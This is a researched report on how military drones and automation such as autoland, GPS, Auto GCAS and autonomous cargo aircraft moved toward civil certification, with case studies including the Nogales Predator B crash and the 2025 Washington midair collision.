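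The Air Force's drones had about twice the accident rate of its crewed aircraft in fiscal 2021 and about two and a half times their rate in 2023, when the service lost six Reapers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one Air Force commander called it "unfair" to describe the Predator's rate as high, because the small fleet flew so many hours. But a rate per flight hour already accounts for that. The commander's stronger argument was that the Predator was getting safer faster than the F-16 had when it was new.

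Measuring mishaps per flight hour also favors drones, because they stay up much longer than fighters. If a Predator flies for 20 hours at a time and an F-16 for two, then at the rates for 2009 to 2013 the Predator would have a Class A mishap about once in 1,000 flights and the F-16 about once in 25,000. The hourly rate is the right one for people who live under a patrol route, but the rate per flight matters more to people who live near an airfield, because drone pilots made many of their mistakes while landing.

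All these rates depend on units reporting their accidents. In June 2013 Army safety officials wrote that the Army's drones had crashed at ten times the rate of its crewed aircraft over the previous nine months. They added that the true figure was higher, because commanders were not reporting many of the accidents.

### The Nogales crash

In 2005 US Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, began flying the Predator B, the unarmed version of the Reaper. On 25 April 2006 its Predator B crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The crash was the first accident to an uncrewed aircraft that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated (NTSB, 2007). The NTSB investigates accidents to public aircraft, except those that the armed forces or intelligence agencies operate. If the Air Force had been flying the drone, it would have investigated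 the crash itself.

The pilot worked for General Atomics, which flew the drone under contract. He flew from one of two almost identical consoles in the ground station, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine's fuel valve if that console was flying the aircraft, and the width of the camera's iris if it was not. The first console froze, so the pilot switched control to the second. He did not consult the checklist, which required matching the levers before switching. The second console's lever was in its usual middle position for the camera, which now closed the fuel valve and stopped the engine.

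To save battery power, the aircraft then shut off its satellite link and its transponder, which reports position and altitude to air traffic controllers. It set off on the route programmed for a loss of contact, but without engine power it glided down out of the airspace the FAA had closed to other aircraft.

Controllers could no longer see the drone and did not know which way it was going, because the agency had changed its route without telling them. A supervisor expected it to fly home by itself, as others had, and after 45 minutes did not know what to do. For nearly three hours, the responsible controllers did not know where the drone, which had a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds, had gone. The control center's manager later explained that he had not thought of the event as an aircraft accident because nobody had been on board.

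The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to Customs and Border Protection named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor as probable causes. The pilot had only 27 hours on the Predator B, and the agency had let him fly it on the condition that an instructor was in the control station. When the console froze, the instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot phoned him.

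Most of the investigation concerned events before that night. Consoles had locked up nine times in three months, including twice that day before takeoff. The usual remedy was to restart the system. Before the last flight, technicians had also swapped a circuit board between the two consoles, which could have moved the fault to the backup. A similar drone that the Coast Guard flew had lost engine power in the same way in July 2004, but its crew restarted the engine in time.

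The FAA had authorized the flights less than a month earlier, on condition that the drone stay away from crowded areas. Because the drone was a public aircraft, the FAA did not oversee its maintenance or its pilots' training. Customs and Border Protection had to act as its own regulator, and the staff overseeing the contractor lacked expertise in engineering and maintenance. The agency told investigators that it did not use a system safety process, such as the one MIL-STD-882 sets out for the armed forces, so it had taken over a military design without the military's substitute for certification. A hazard assessment would have required somebody to record the console's lockups and accept the risk by name, though the Air Force's own crash record suggests that it would not have guaranteed a better console.

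The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 of them to Customs and Border Protection. It asked the agency to have General Atomics change the system so that the engine could not be shut down by accident, to find the cause of the lockups, to keep a backup pilot available and to plan lost-link routes that kept the drone away from people. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA, the board asked for transponders that keep working on battery power and for a rule requiring every drone operator to report safety-related malfunctions within 30 days. The FAA told the board that it had begun requiring these reports, but the board still worried that nobody would analyze them because the flights were government operations.

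The NTSB's published review discussed parts of the FAA authorization only in general terms because Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had classed all of it as security sensitive. Eighteen months after the crash, CBP and General Atomics had still not given investigators the details of a proposed fix for the levers. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to adopt its recommendations. Its chairman, Mark Rosenker, said the case raised questions about the different standards for crewed and uncrewed aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

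### Euro Hawk

Germany tried to get proper approval to fly a military drone in shared airspace, but gave up. In 2007 it ordered a prototype of the Euro Hawk, a Global Hawk with German equipment for intercepting radio and radar signals, to replace aging crewed aircraft. The prototype flew from California to Bavaria in 2011. In May 2013 the defense minister, Thomas de Maizière, cancelled the plan to buy more after his ministry estimated that approval for regular flights in European airspace would cost another €500 million to €600 million, with no guarantee of success. By then Germany had spent more than €500 million.

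The Global Hawk had been flying for the US Air Force for more than a decade, and its accident record was becoming good. The German examiners, however, wanted documents showing how each part could fail and with what consequences. They also wanted the drone to have a way to avoid other aircraft, but it had no approved system for that. The American manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, did not hand over all the technical documents they requested. The US Air Force had managed without this evidence because it could climb the drone through closed airspace until it was above the airliners. Years of safe flights under that arrangement could not show how the drone would behave in traffic.

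Northrop Grumman and its European partner EADS rejected the ministry's account and said the approval problems could be solved at a lower cost. Germany's federal auditors criticized the ministry for continuing long after it should have seen the difficulty. The office that would have issued the certificate belonged to the German armed forces, so the obstacle was more a military certifier keeping to its requirements than a civil regulator blocking a military aircraft. In 2020 Germany decided to put the sensors in crewed Bombardier business jets, a type already certified for civil use.

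Military service need not end this way if the buyer asks for the evidence at the start. General Atomics designed a later version of the Reaper to a NATO airworthiness standard. In 2025 Britain's Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up in response to the Nimrod loss, gave the RAF's model a type certificate that allows it to fly over populated areas. The Reaper's years of combat flying did not earn this approval, and the company had to build the aircraft for it.

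### Border surveillance and police robots

Military ways of using drones carried over to civilian agencies along with the aircraft. Customs and Border Protection lent its drones to other agencies, and in June 2011 a North Dakota sheriff used one during an armed standoff that began over stray cattle. The drone showed that three men on a farm were unarmed, and officers moved in to arrest them. The agency flew a Predator B over Minneapolis in May 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, and flew Predator Bs over protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Congress had funded the aircraft to watch the border, but no aviation rule prevented the new use, because aircraft certification and flight permission cover the danger of a crash and do not restrict whom the camera may watch.

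Nobody had independently checked whether the drones did their first job well, either. In December 2014 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported that Customs and Border Protection could not show that the program had made the border more secure. Each flight hour cost $12,255, about five times the agency's own figure. The border program had no equivalent of the military's operational test, which might have shown earlier how well the drones worked.

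In Dallas on 7 July 2016, a gunman killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. It is the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot. An officer controlled the robot throughout, so it did not operate autonomously. The police chief, David Brown, said that any other plan would have exposed his officers to grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone.

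American troops in Iraq had earlier strapped mines to small scouting robots and sent them toward insurgents, according to the military analyst P. W. Singer. The Dallas officers may have known of this or come up with the idea themselves. Within hours, they turned a robot built to protect people from bombs into a weapon, without any approval process for the new use.

A 2021 California law requires police departments to get approval from elected local officials for their use of military equipment, including robots. The San Francisco police proposed a policy that would let robots use deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work as well. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, after amending it so that only a few senior officers could authorize such force. The vote provoked protests, and a week later the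 board reversed itself and temporarily barred robots from using deadly force.

The San Francisco rule resembles military risk acceptance because it names the official who must decide. Unlike with military risk acceptance, the public could read the policy before anyone used it and could get it changed. Dallas had no such rule, and its officers made the decision during a siege. A legislature cannot foresee every emergency, and the Dallas siege is a fair example. That is the argument for leaving such decisions to police commanders, but a standing policy can still allow for emergencies, as the San Francisco draft did.

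### Where civilians went first

Most police departments fly small quadcopters that came from the consumer market, not the military. The French company Parrot sold one controlled by phone in 2010, and the Chinese company DJI released its Phantom in 2013. Photographers, farmers and hobbyists learned to fly them years before most soldiers did. When police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, they used commercial quadcopters under FAA waivers.

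In 2014 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began granting exemptions that let individual companies fly small drones commercially, starting with film and television producers. By 2016 it had issued thousands. That year it replaced most of them with a general rule, Part 107, its first operating requirements for commercial drones weighing up to 55 pounds, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news service. Under the rule, a pilot must pass a test and keep the drone in sight. The first version allowed flights only in daylight, and in 2021 the FAA eased the restrictions on flying at night and over people. The drone needs no airworthiness certificate, because the FAA relies on its low weight, low altitude and nearby pilot to limit the harm it can do.

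Part 107 keeps companies from flying long routes because operators need an individual waiver to fly a drone beyond their sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, from August 2026, notes that this seriously limits inspections after a disaster, when the area can extend for dozens of miles. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make such flights routine. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the August 2025 proposal covers package delivery, farming, surveying and flight testing, among other uses. For larger drones, the FAA would have to accept the maker's declaration that they meet agreed industry standards, a much less demanding requirement than a type certificate.

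Part 108 has missed several deadlines. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024, and President Trump ordered a final rule by 1 February 2026, but that date passed without one, as DroneXL (2026) reported. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House had been reviewing the final text since 10 July and had not finished by 3 December 2026. The statutory deadline is 7 December.

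The hardest dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would in some circumstances have to yield to a drone, although not near airports or over the most crowded areas. Private pilots have long flown without broadcasting equipment, and the FAA reopened its request for comments on this point in January 2026. The GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

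Military experience helped very little here, although the armed forces had flown drones out of their pilots' sight for decades. When the Washington Post examined the military's large drones in 2014, most carried no radar or anti-collision system, and the services kept them apart from other traffic instead. This was a reasonable way to protect airliners, but it meant that millions of military flight hours produced little evidence on the question the FAA now has to settle.

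### Ukraine's fast approvals

In the war in Ukraine, drones moved from civilian to military use, the reverse of the usual direction. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, soldiers on both sides used DJI quadcopters to find targets and drop grenades. DJI suspended sales in both countries that April, saying it did not want its products used in combat, but the drones kept arriving through other channels. Ukrainian workshops then began fitting explosives to racing drones, which hobbyists fly through a camera feed. By 2024 Ukraine was making well over a million of these armed drones a year.

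Ukraine's armed forces could not have adopted so many designs under the peacetime rules, under which state trials of a new drone could take a year or more. The Ministry of Defense shortened the tests to weeks, after which the drone receives a stock number and the state can buy it. Brave1, a government-backed accelerator, runs an online market where units buy the equipment they prefer with points earned for hits they can confirm on video, so a manufacturer whose drones miss soon loses customers.

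The approval process therefore allows very high failure rates. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, but that such drones still accounted for most of the Russian equipment Ukraine was damaging and destroying. A commander can afford to lose four drones to hit a tank with the fifth if each drone costs a few hundred dollars and the tank costs millions.

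Russian jamming brings down a large share of the drones in that estimate, and others fail because of bad weather, inexperienced pilots or loose wiring. The cause may hardly matter to a commander who can send another drone at the same target. But a civil regulator deciding whether a delivery drone can fly over a school needs to know how often it would come down with nobody trying to stop it. A count of hits does not provide that rate, even if it covers millions of drones.

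## Aircraft automation that went from military service to civil approval

A civil regulator's requirement for a known failure rate can lead to changes in a system that armed forces already trust. The Royal Air Force accepted automatic landing for its bombers in 1961, but the equipment was much altered to meet this requirement before a British airline first used it on a passenger flight in 1965.

### Automatic landing

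Britain lost aircraft and crews to fog during the Second World War, when bombers sometimes came home in the early morning to find every runway covered. In 1945 and 1946 the government formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit to work on landing in fog for RAF, naval and civil aircraft. The unit started from a wartime American radio system, the forerunner of the instrument landing system that airports still use. Its beams guided aircraft toward the runway, but in the 1940s they were accurate enough only down to about 200 feet. At that height the pilot had to see the runway or abandon the landing.

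The unit added two guides for the last 200 feet. Cables about a mile long on either side of the runway emitted a signal that kept the aircraft on the centerline. A new radio altimeter, accurate to about two feet, let the autopilot raise the nose at the right moment before touchdown. The unit first demonstrated the system in July 1950 and had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings by October 1958. *Blind Landing*, by the unit's superintendent, Charnley, describes a single-channel system. It had only one set of equipment, so a fault could leave the aircraft without guidance a few feet above the ground.

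The RAF accepted that risk. In 1954 it had asked for automatic landing on the V-bombers, which carried Britain's nuclear weapons and had to operate in any weather. Airlines needed a safer system. Britain's civil regulator, the Air Registration Board, reasoned that pilots had roughly one fatal accident in a million landings and that a machine should do ten times better, or about one in ten million.

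As with military hazard estimates, testers could not prove such a low rate by counting accidents. Even if none of the unit's 2,000 landings had ended in an accident, they would have shown only, with 95 percent confidence, that the accident rate was below about one in 670 landings.

Designers met the target through redundancy instead. The Trident, a British airliner, had three landing channels with no parts in common. If one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it and continued with the remaining pair. If each channel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in the final seconds of a landing, and losing guidance then were always fatal, a single-channel aircraft would crash a thousand times as often as the target allowed. With three channels, the chance of at least two failing would be about 3 in 100 million, which is within the target. This calculation holds only if the channels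 fail independently, so a shared power supply or sensor could invalidate it.

The civil standard also improved military aircraft. *Automatic Landing* (Majendie, 1963) reported that the manufacturer Smiths already had landing systems in full production for RAF bombers and transports. A second generation, built to "a civil standard of safety", would go first to the Trident airliner and the Belfast, an RAF freighter.

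Some people thought civil aviation was too cautious. The Spectator's *Fog Landings for Airliners* (1963) argued that airlines should accept the small risk that remained. The first automatic landing in scheduled airline service came in June 1965, according to Airways' *World's First Automatic Landing*, but airlines did not routinely land in dense fog until the 1970s. Mayes's *Autolanding and Safety* (1968) explained that the regulator's requirements for blind landing still existed only as technical notes and drafts, because it was reluctant to invent arbitrary rules for something so new. According to Brown and Gurney's *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, the accepted international view was that an aircraft needed a "fail operational" system, which keeps working after a fault, when visibility on the runway fell below 400 meters.

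By 1980, Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in airline service. The methods engineers developed for the Trident helped shape later safety rules for airliner systems, including the one-in-a-billion benchmark.

### GPS

Civil aviation uses GPS, a satellite network that the US military built and still runs. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position, and a receiver calculates its own location from how long the signals take to arrive. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The Reagan administration then promised civilians free use of GPS once it was finished. The Pentagon deliberately degraded the public signal, leaving errors of up to about 100 meters, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000.

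Accuracy was one obstacle to relying on GPS in flight, and undetected satellite faults were another. A satellite with a faulty clock can send a signal that looks normal but gives a wrong position. On 1 January 2004, one satellite did this for nearly three hours before its military operators marked it as unhealthy. Aviation authorities therefore require integrity, meaning a prompt warning whenever the position may be dangerously wrong.

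Receivers can provide some of this protection themselves. A receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and the time. With a fifth it can check whether the signals are consistent, and with a sixth it can usually identify a faulty signal and ignore it. In the 1990s the FAA let pilots navigate with approved GPS receivers that made this check, at first only as a supplement to other equipment.

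The FAA built its own network to monitor GPS, the Wide Area Augmentation System, so that aircraft could use GPS for precise approaches to a runway. Ground stations at exactly known locations compare those locations with the ones GPS reports, and a separate satellite relays corrections and warnings to aircraft within about six seconds. The chance of an undetected dangerous error could be no more than about one in ten million per approach, similar to the British target for automatic landing. The contractor could not at first prove that the network met this requirement. The network entered service in July 2003, several years late and eight years after the Air Force declared GPS fully operational.

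The FAA approved the GPS receivers and added an independent check on the military's satellites, which it neither controlled nor certified. A regulator could treat an autonomous machine the same way if a separate monitor could detect its errors. Detecting errors is easy for GPS because the ground stations' exact positions are known, but a neural network's monitor often has no such reference.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

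The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn, lose their sense of which way is up, or focus on a target for too long. In *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, Weber (2024) attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together.

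Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this escape path with a stored terrain map and takes control only when the path is about to come closer to the ground than a set margin. The software then flies the escape maneuver and returns control to the pilot. It uses this escape path because fighter pilots often dive toward the ground on purpose, so projecting the current path forward instead would cause constant false alarms.

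Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, specifies that the system should activate only when needed to prevent a collision. The system's designers ranked this rule above preventing crashes because pilots would switch off a system that kept interfering. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in May 2016 the system rolled an F-16 upright after an allied pilot lost consciousness on a training flight. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of pilot deaths from ground collisions, which would be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths. The counts of saves are stronger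 evidence than this estimate, because engineers can check each save against recorded flight data.

The Air Force was slow to adopt Auto GCAS even though the system did not need civil certification. Engineers had tested early versions on a research F-16 in the 1980s, but the Air Force began installing the system in its main F-16 fleet only in September 2014. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

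Civil aviation has adopted little of the military's automatic ground collision avoidance technology. NASA engineers put a version of the software on a smartphone, flew it on a small drone and offered it to makers of light aircraft. No regulator appears to have certified an airliner system that takes control from the pilot in the same way. Airliners carry terrain warning systems, but the pilot must pull up.

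The transfer is also difficult because airliners cannot pull up as hard as fighters. Airliners need only be strong enough for about 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g), and 1 g of that holds the aircraft up. A fighter pulling 5 g has 4 g left to bend its path upward, while an airliner at its limit has 1.5 g. At the same speed and dive angle, the airliner therefore needs about 2.7 times as much height to recover. An airliner system would have to activate much earlier, when the pilots might still be flying a normal approach near high ground. A false activation could also injure passengers who were not wearing seat belts.

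Civil regulators will approve automation that takes control in an emergency. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which lands a light aircraft if the pilot can't, although no armed force had used it first.

### The K-MAX cargo helicopter

The piloted K-MAX had a civil certificate long before the Marines needed it, so only the equipment that replaced the pilot lacked civil approval. In the Navy's tests before deployment, the uncrewed version had to carry 6,000 pounds of cargo a day for five days. It delivered 33,400 pounds in all, about 11 percent more than required, according to Air & Space Magazine. Some people in the military still doubted that drones suited cargo work, partly because the K-MAX was larger than an Apache attack helicopter and carried less than supply trucks. But it could fly for up to 12 hours at a time and in some weather unsuitable for crewed aircraft, Helicopters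 Magazine reported.

Weather contributed to the crash of an unmanned K-MAX helicopter in Afghanistan on 5 June 2013. A Marine spokesman said the helicopter had been flying to a set location without a pilot's input (KPBS, *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan*, 2013). The ground crew expected a 15 mph headwind near the outpost, but a tailwind destabilized the helicopter and the operators could not save it (Lamoth, *Why pilots couldn’t stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing*, 2014). The crash destroyed the $11.1 million aircraft, and the Washington Post obtained the investigation report through a freedom-of-information request (Aviation Safety Network, *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 156603*).

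American civil rules require a helicopter to stay controllable near the ground in winds of at least 17 knots, or about 20 mph, from any direction. The tailwind that the Marines' helicopter met was within that limit if it was about as strong as the expected headwind. A civil certifier would have asked how the automated controls behaved in such a wind with a load hanging below before anyone relied on them, but the Marines found out only when they lost the helicopter.

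The uncrewed K-MAX never became an established civil product. Kaman announced a kit in 2021 that would let commercial operators fly the helicopter without a pilot, but two years later it announced the end of K-MAX production. No uncrewed version appears to have received a civil type certificate.

### Agility Prime

In 2020 the Air Force set out to help a civil industry through military contracts and approvals. Its innovation arm, AFWERX, launched Agility Prime to support electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, which companies such as Joby, Archer and BETA hoped to sell as air taxis and cargo carriers. In August 2024 Archer delivered its first Midnight aircraft under a contract worth up to $142 million. According to AFWERX, the Defense Department had already accepted the aircraft's military airworthiness assessment.

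By then the Air Force was losing interest. Program leaders acknowledged that battery-powered aircraft lacked the range to be useful to the service (Reim, *AFWERX Says Agility Prime eVTOLs Lack Range, Shifts To Hybrid*). RAND, a research organization, recommended spending less on the technology. The Air Force requested about $20 million for AFWERX in fiscal 2025, down from $83.3 million a year earlier (FLYING, *U.S. Air Force Should Scale Back Investment in eVTOL Tech*). In 2025 the service decided to request money only to wind the program down. Its chief of staff, General David Allvin, said the service's budget was limited, so it favored projects that had a "transition partner", meaning somebody ready to take up the result (Aviation Today, *AFWERX Agility Prime to Take Hit in FY 2026 Budget*, 2025).

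No electric air taxi had an FAA type certificate by the start of December 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). General Aviation News' *BETA Technologies Earns Landmark FAA Airworthiness Certification* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the FAA gave BETA's vertical-takeoff aircraft a special airworthiness certificate for flights with prospective buyers, the first such certificate for an aircraft of this kind. It does not approve the design for ordinary commercial service.

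Joby delivered an aircraft to an Air Force base in 2023, but in mid-2026 the company still had "a finite amount of work" to do before it could begin flight tests "for credit", according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. Flights earn credit toward FAA approval when the agency has accepted the test plan and confirmed that the aircraft matches the design under review. A prototype that flew for the Air Force years earlier usually does not match the final design, so engineers can learn a great deal from its flights, but the flights do not count toward approval.

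### Reliable Robotics and Merlin

Reliable Robotics and Merlin are fitting automation to the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine plane that already has a civil certificate. Each company therefore needs only a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to a certified design. Reliable's system keeps the autopilot on throughout the flight, while an operator on the ground handles the radio. Merlin wants its software to handle radio calls with air traffic controllers as well.

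FLYING's *Reliable Robotics Earns Military Airworthiness for Remotely Piloted Caravan* reports that Reliable Robotics already has military airworthiness approval, which allows test flights and missions for the Air Force. In August 2025 the Air Force agreed to pay $17.4 million for an automated Caravan, including integration and testing. Reliable Robotics (2025) called the technology "FAA-certifiable", which is a forecast rather than an approval.

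Military approval can come sooner partly because it can be limited to a particular use. Trank (2024) compared the military and civil systems in *Civil & Military Certification Programs*, writing as Merlin's senior certification manager after two decades in FAA certification work. For research projects, the Air Force can use a "non-standard" assessment that rates hazards under MIL-STD-882 and needs no certification basis. Military staff install the equipment and check that it matches the approved design. The Air Force then releases the aircraft for the particular use, with whatever risk it has accepted. A civil regulator cannot simply adopt that finding, because nobody has checked the whole design against the civil rules.

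Merlin has come closest to a civil certificate through a separate program in New Zealand. New Zealand's civil aviation authority and the FAA agreed on the certification basis in 2021, two years before Merlin signed up to demonstrate its system on an Air Force tanker. In August 2026 the New Zealand authority accepted the test evidence for Merlin's flight control computer and automated radio system, one stage short of final compliance, according to AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026). Merlin had also flown commercial cargo in New Zealand since early 2024.

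Neither Merlin nor Reliable had a civil certificate for its autonomy system in late 2026, and the target dates have moved. *U.S. Air Force Buys Autonomous Freighter from Reliable Robotics* (Weitering, 2025) reported that Reliable's earlier target was for a first version that would assist a pilot. *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (AIN, 2026) reported that Joby had moved its passenger flights to 2027.

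| Company | Earlier target | Latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Civil certificate by the end of 2025 (set in October 2024) | No date given |
| Reliable Robotics | First approval possible in 2026 (reported in August 2025) | 2028 |
| Joby | Commercial flights by the end of 2026 (reported in mid-2026) | 2027 |

Merlin's military work has slipped too. Trank's 2024 schedule had Merlin's system flying on the C-130J transport in the third quarter of 2025, but the design did not pass its critical review until June 2026. Still, military customers let the company try things that a civil authority might not yet allow. US Africa Command is paying Merlin $500,000 to fly a Caravan in Morocco to collect simulated casualties, with no pilot aboard and no continuous control from the ground, according to *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* (Ryan, 2026).

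### Whether military service shortened civil approval

DroneXL (2026) stated that Reliable's Air Force flight hours "feed directly into the FAA case" for certification. The FAA does not appear to have confirmed this, but it may prove partly true, since a regulator can consider service history alongside other evidence. The clearest precedent is the ScanEagle and Puma drones, whose 2013 restricted certificates relied on the military's acceptance of the designs. That route does not suit a company that wants to carry freight for any customer.

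The FAA has meanwhile set up its own data source. In October 2026, Reliable's automated Caravan began flying at Albuquerque's main airport, which handles both civil and military traffic, under the same federal trial program as the Chaparral cargo drone. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the flights will help the FAA develop certification standards.

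Military money and flying shortened the development of automatic landing and GPS, and airlines would probably have waited much longer for either without them. But engineers still had to add the extra landing channels and the monitoring network that civil approval depended on. The recent programs have not yet shown a comparable benefit to civil approval, though nobody can know how long the companies involved would have taken without the military.

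In the second quarter of 2026, Merlin relied mainly on investors, rather than military work, to pay for development. It earned $2.2 million, nearly all from the US government, and spent $27.3 million. Delivering the government work cost slightly more than Merlin earned from it. The contracts may still have helped Merlin attract those investors.

Military service could shorten civil approval more if the civil regulator took part from the start. The Blind Landing Experimental Unit came closest to this, because its job covered civil aircraft from the beginning and it worked with the civil regulator on the safety target. Germany asked for evidence on the Euro Hawk only after the design was finished, then gave up on the aircraft. A company that flies cargo for the Air Force could ask the FAA beforehand which measurements the agency would accept, and use an aircraft that matches the design the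 company wants to certify. The Air Force would have to tolerate some delay and let the company share its failures, including any that an accident investigation had kept confidential.

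## Accidents and disputes where exempt systems share civil airspace

A military system can harm civilians without entering civilian use. On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter. The helicopter was a public aircraft, so the Army oversaw its maintenance and crew training. In February 2026, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, in a dispute over a counter-drone laser that the Pentagon had let border officers use.

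### ADS-B and the exception for sensitive missions

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) lets aircraft report their own positions. An aircraft with ADS-B Out transmits its identity, GPS position, altitude and velocity once a second. Controllers receive the signal, which is usually more accurate than radar. An aircraft with ADS-B In receives other aircraft's signals and can show them to its pilots. Since January 2020 the FAA has required ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and in the controlled airspace around busy airports, but it has not required ADS-B In.

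Anyone with an inexpensive receiver can pick up ADS-B signals, and private websites use them to map flights in real time. The Pentagon raised this problem when the FAA proposed requiring ADS-B in 2007, but the final rule of 2010 contained no exception for national security. According to NBAA (2019), a business aviation association, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 stopped the Transportation Department from requiring the equipment on military aircraft such as fighters and bombers.

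In July 2019, the FAA added an exception to 14 CFR 91.225(f) and put it into effect before taking public comments. The exception lets crews turn off ADS-B Out on sensitive government missions for defense, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement if transmitting would compromise the mission's security or endanger people. The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) gives combat air patrols, border surveillance and the transport of important officials as examples.

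Under this rule, each agency decides which of its missions are sensitive. The FAA said it would not make its own national security assessment. It checks whether air traffic control can accommodate the flights safely, and it authorizes broad types of mission for the whole Defense Department instead of individual flights. The FAA reasoned that case-by-case approval could delay urgent missions, and it expected no effect on safety. It also expected that agencies would not use the exception routinely, but it did not make this a requirement. The FAA kept the power to change an authorization if the flights harmed air traffic.

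### The collision near Washington

The Black Hawk's pilot was taking an annual evaluation using night vision goggles, with an instructor beside her. They were following Route 4, a helicopter path along the Potomac River with a ceiling of 200 feet. The jet, arriving from Wichita, had been heading for runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33, whose approach crosses Route 4.

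About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. Because of poor radio reception, the crew missed the word "circling", from which they would have known that the jet was about to turn across their path. The instructor answered that he had the jet in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for keeping clear of the other aircraft. He was probably looking at the wrong airplane. Several were approaching from the south, and from the helicopter they looked like a tight cluster of lights.

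Investigators also simulated the warnings that better equipment could have given. The table combines their results with the actual events, as NTSB chair Homendy describes them in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

| Time before collision | Actual event | Simulated warning |
|---|---|---|
| 59 seconds | | An alert based on ADS-B In tells the jet's crew that traffic is ahead, low and three miles away |
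| 48 seconds | | An app on the helicopter crew's tablets shows and sounds an alert |
| 35 seconds | | A second alert tells the jet's crew that the traffic is two miles away |
| About 20 seconds | The controller asks whether the helicopter crew can see the jet; the jet's own equipment announces "Traffic, traffic" | |
| About 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief press of a microphone switch in the helicopter blocks the words | |
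| 6 seconds | The instructor asks the pilot to move left, toward the jet's path | |
| 1 second | The jet's pilots react with alarm and pull back on the controls | |

The helicopter's crew had tablets that could display ADS-B In traffic, but other pilots in the unit told investigators that they rarely looked at theirs on these low routes because flying took all their attention. They also couldn't have heard an alert, because the tablets were not connected to their helmets and the cabin was loud.

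The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed. It could issue commands to climb or descend, but its software suppresses them below 900 feet during a descent because they would often be false alarms. The pilots had been trained not to maneuver on the milder "traffic" warning alone.

### The causes the safety board found

The NTSB's probable cause for the DCA mid-air collision included the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review its routes regularly or act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, according to Just Helicopters. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* also lists the tower staff's loss of awareness under a heavy workload and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter errors.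 The contributing factors included the limits of collision-avoidance technology and the Army's weak safety management.

On the FAA's route, a helicopter flying at the 200-foot limit over the river's eastern shore would have passed about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach to runway 33. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, 78 feet above the helicopter's limit. The helicopter's crew probably did not know they were too high, because their altimeter was likely reading about 100 feet too low. Errors that size are within the tolerances for such instruments, so an altimeter in working order could be wrong by more than the separation the route provided.

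The FAA had plenty of warning. After a near miss in 2013, a group formed by controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing this part of Route 4, but the agency did neither. Its data from January 2018 to February 2025 contained 348 cases in which a helicopter on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 500 feet of an airplane. The agency could not show that it had carried out the annual route reviews its own rules required. These were failures by a civil regulator, and no defense exemption had prevented it from acting.

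### How much the exemption contributed

The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out, which was the subject of much of the later debate in Congress. The NTSB concluded that the missing signal did not contribute to the accident. The helicopter's transponder was answering radar, so the controller could see its position, and the automatic conflict alert would have reached the controller at about the same time with ADS-B Out. The jet had no ADS-B In to receive a broadcast.

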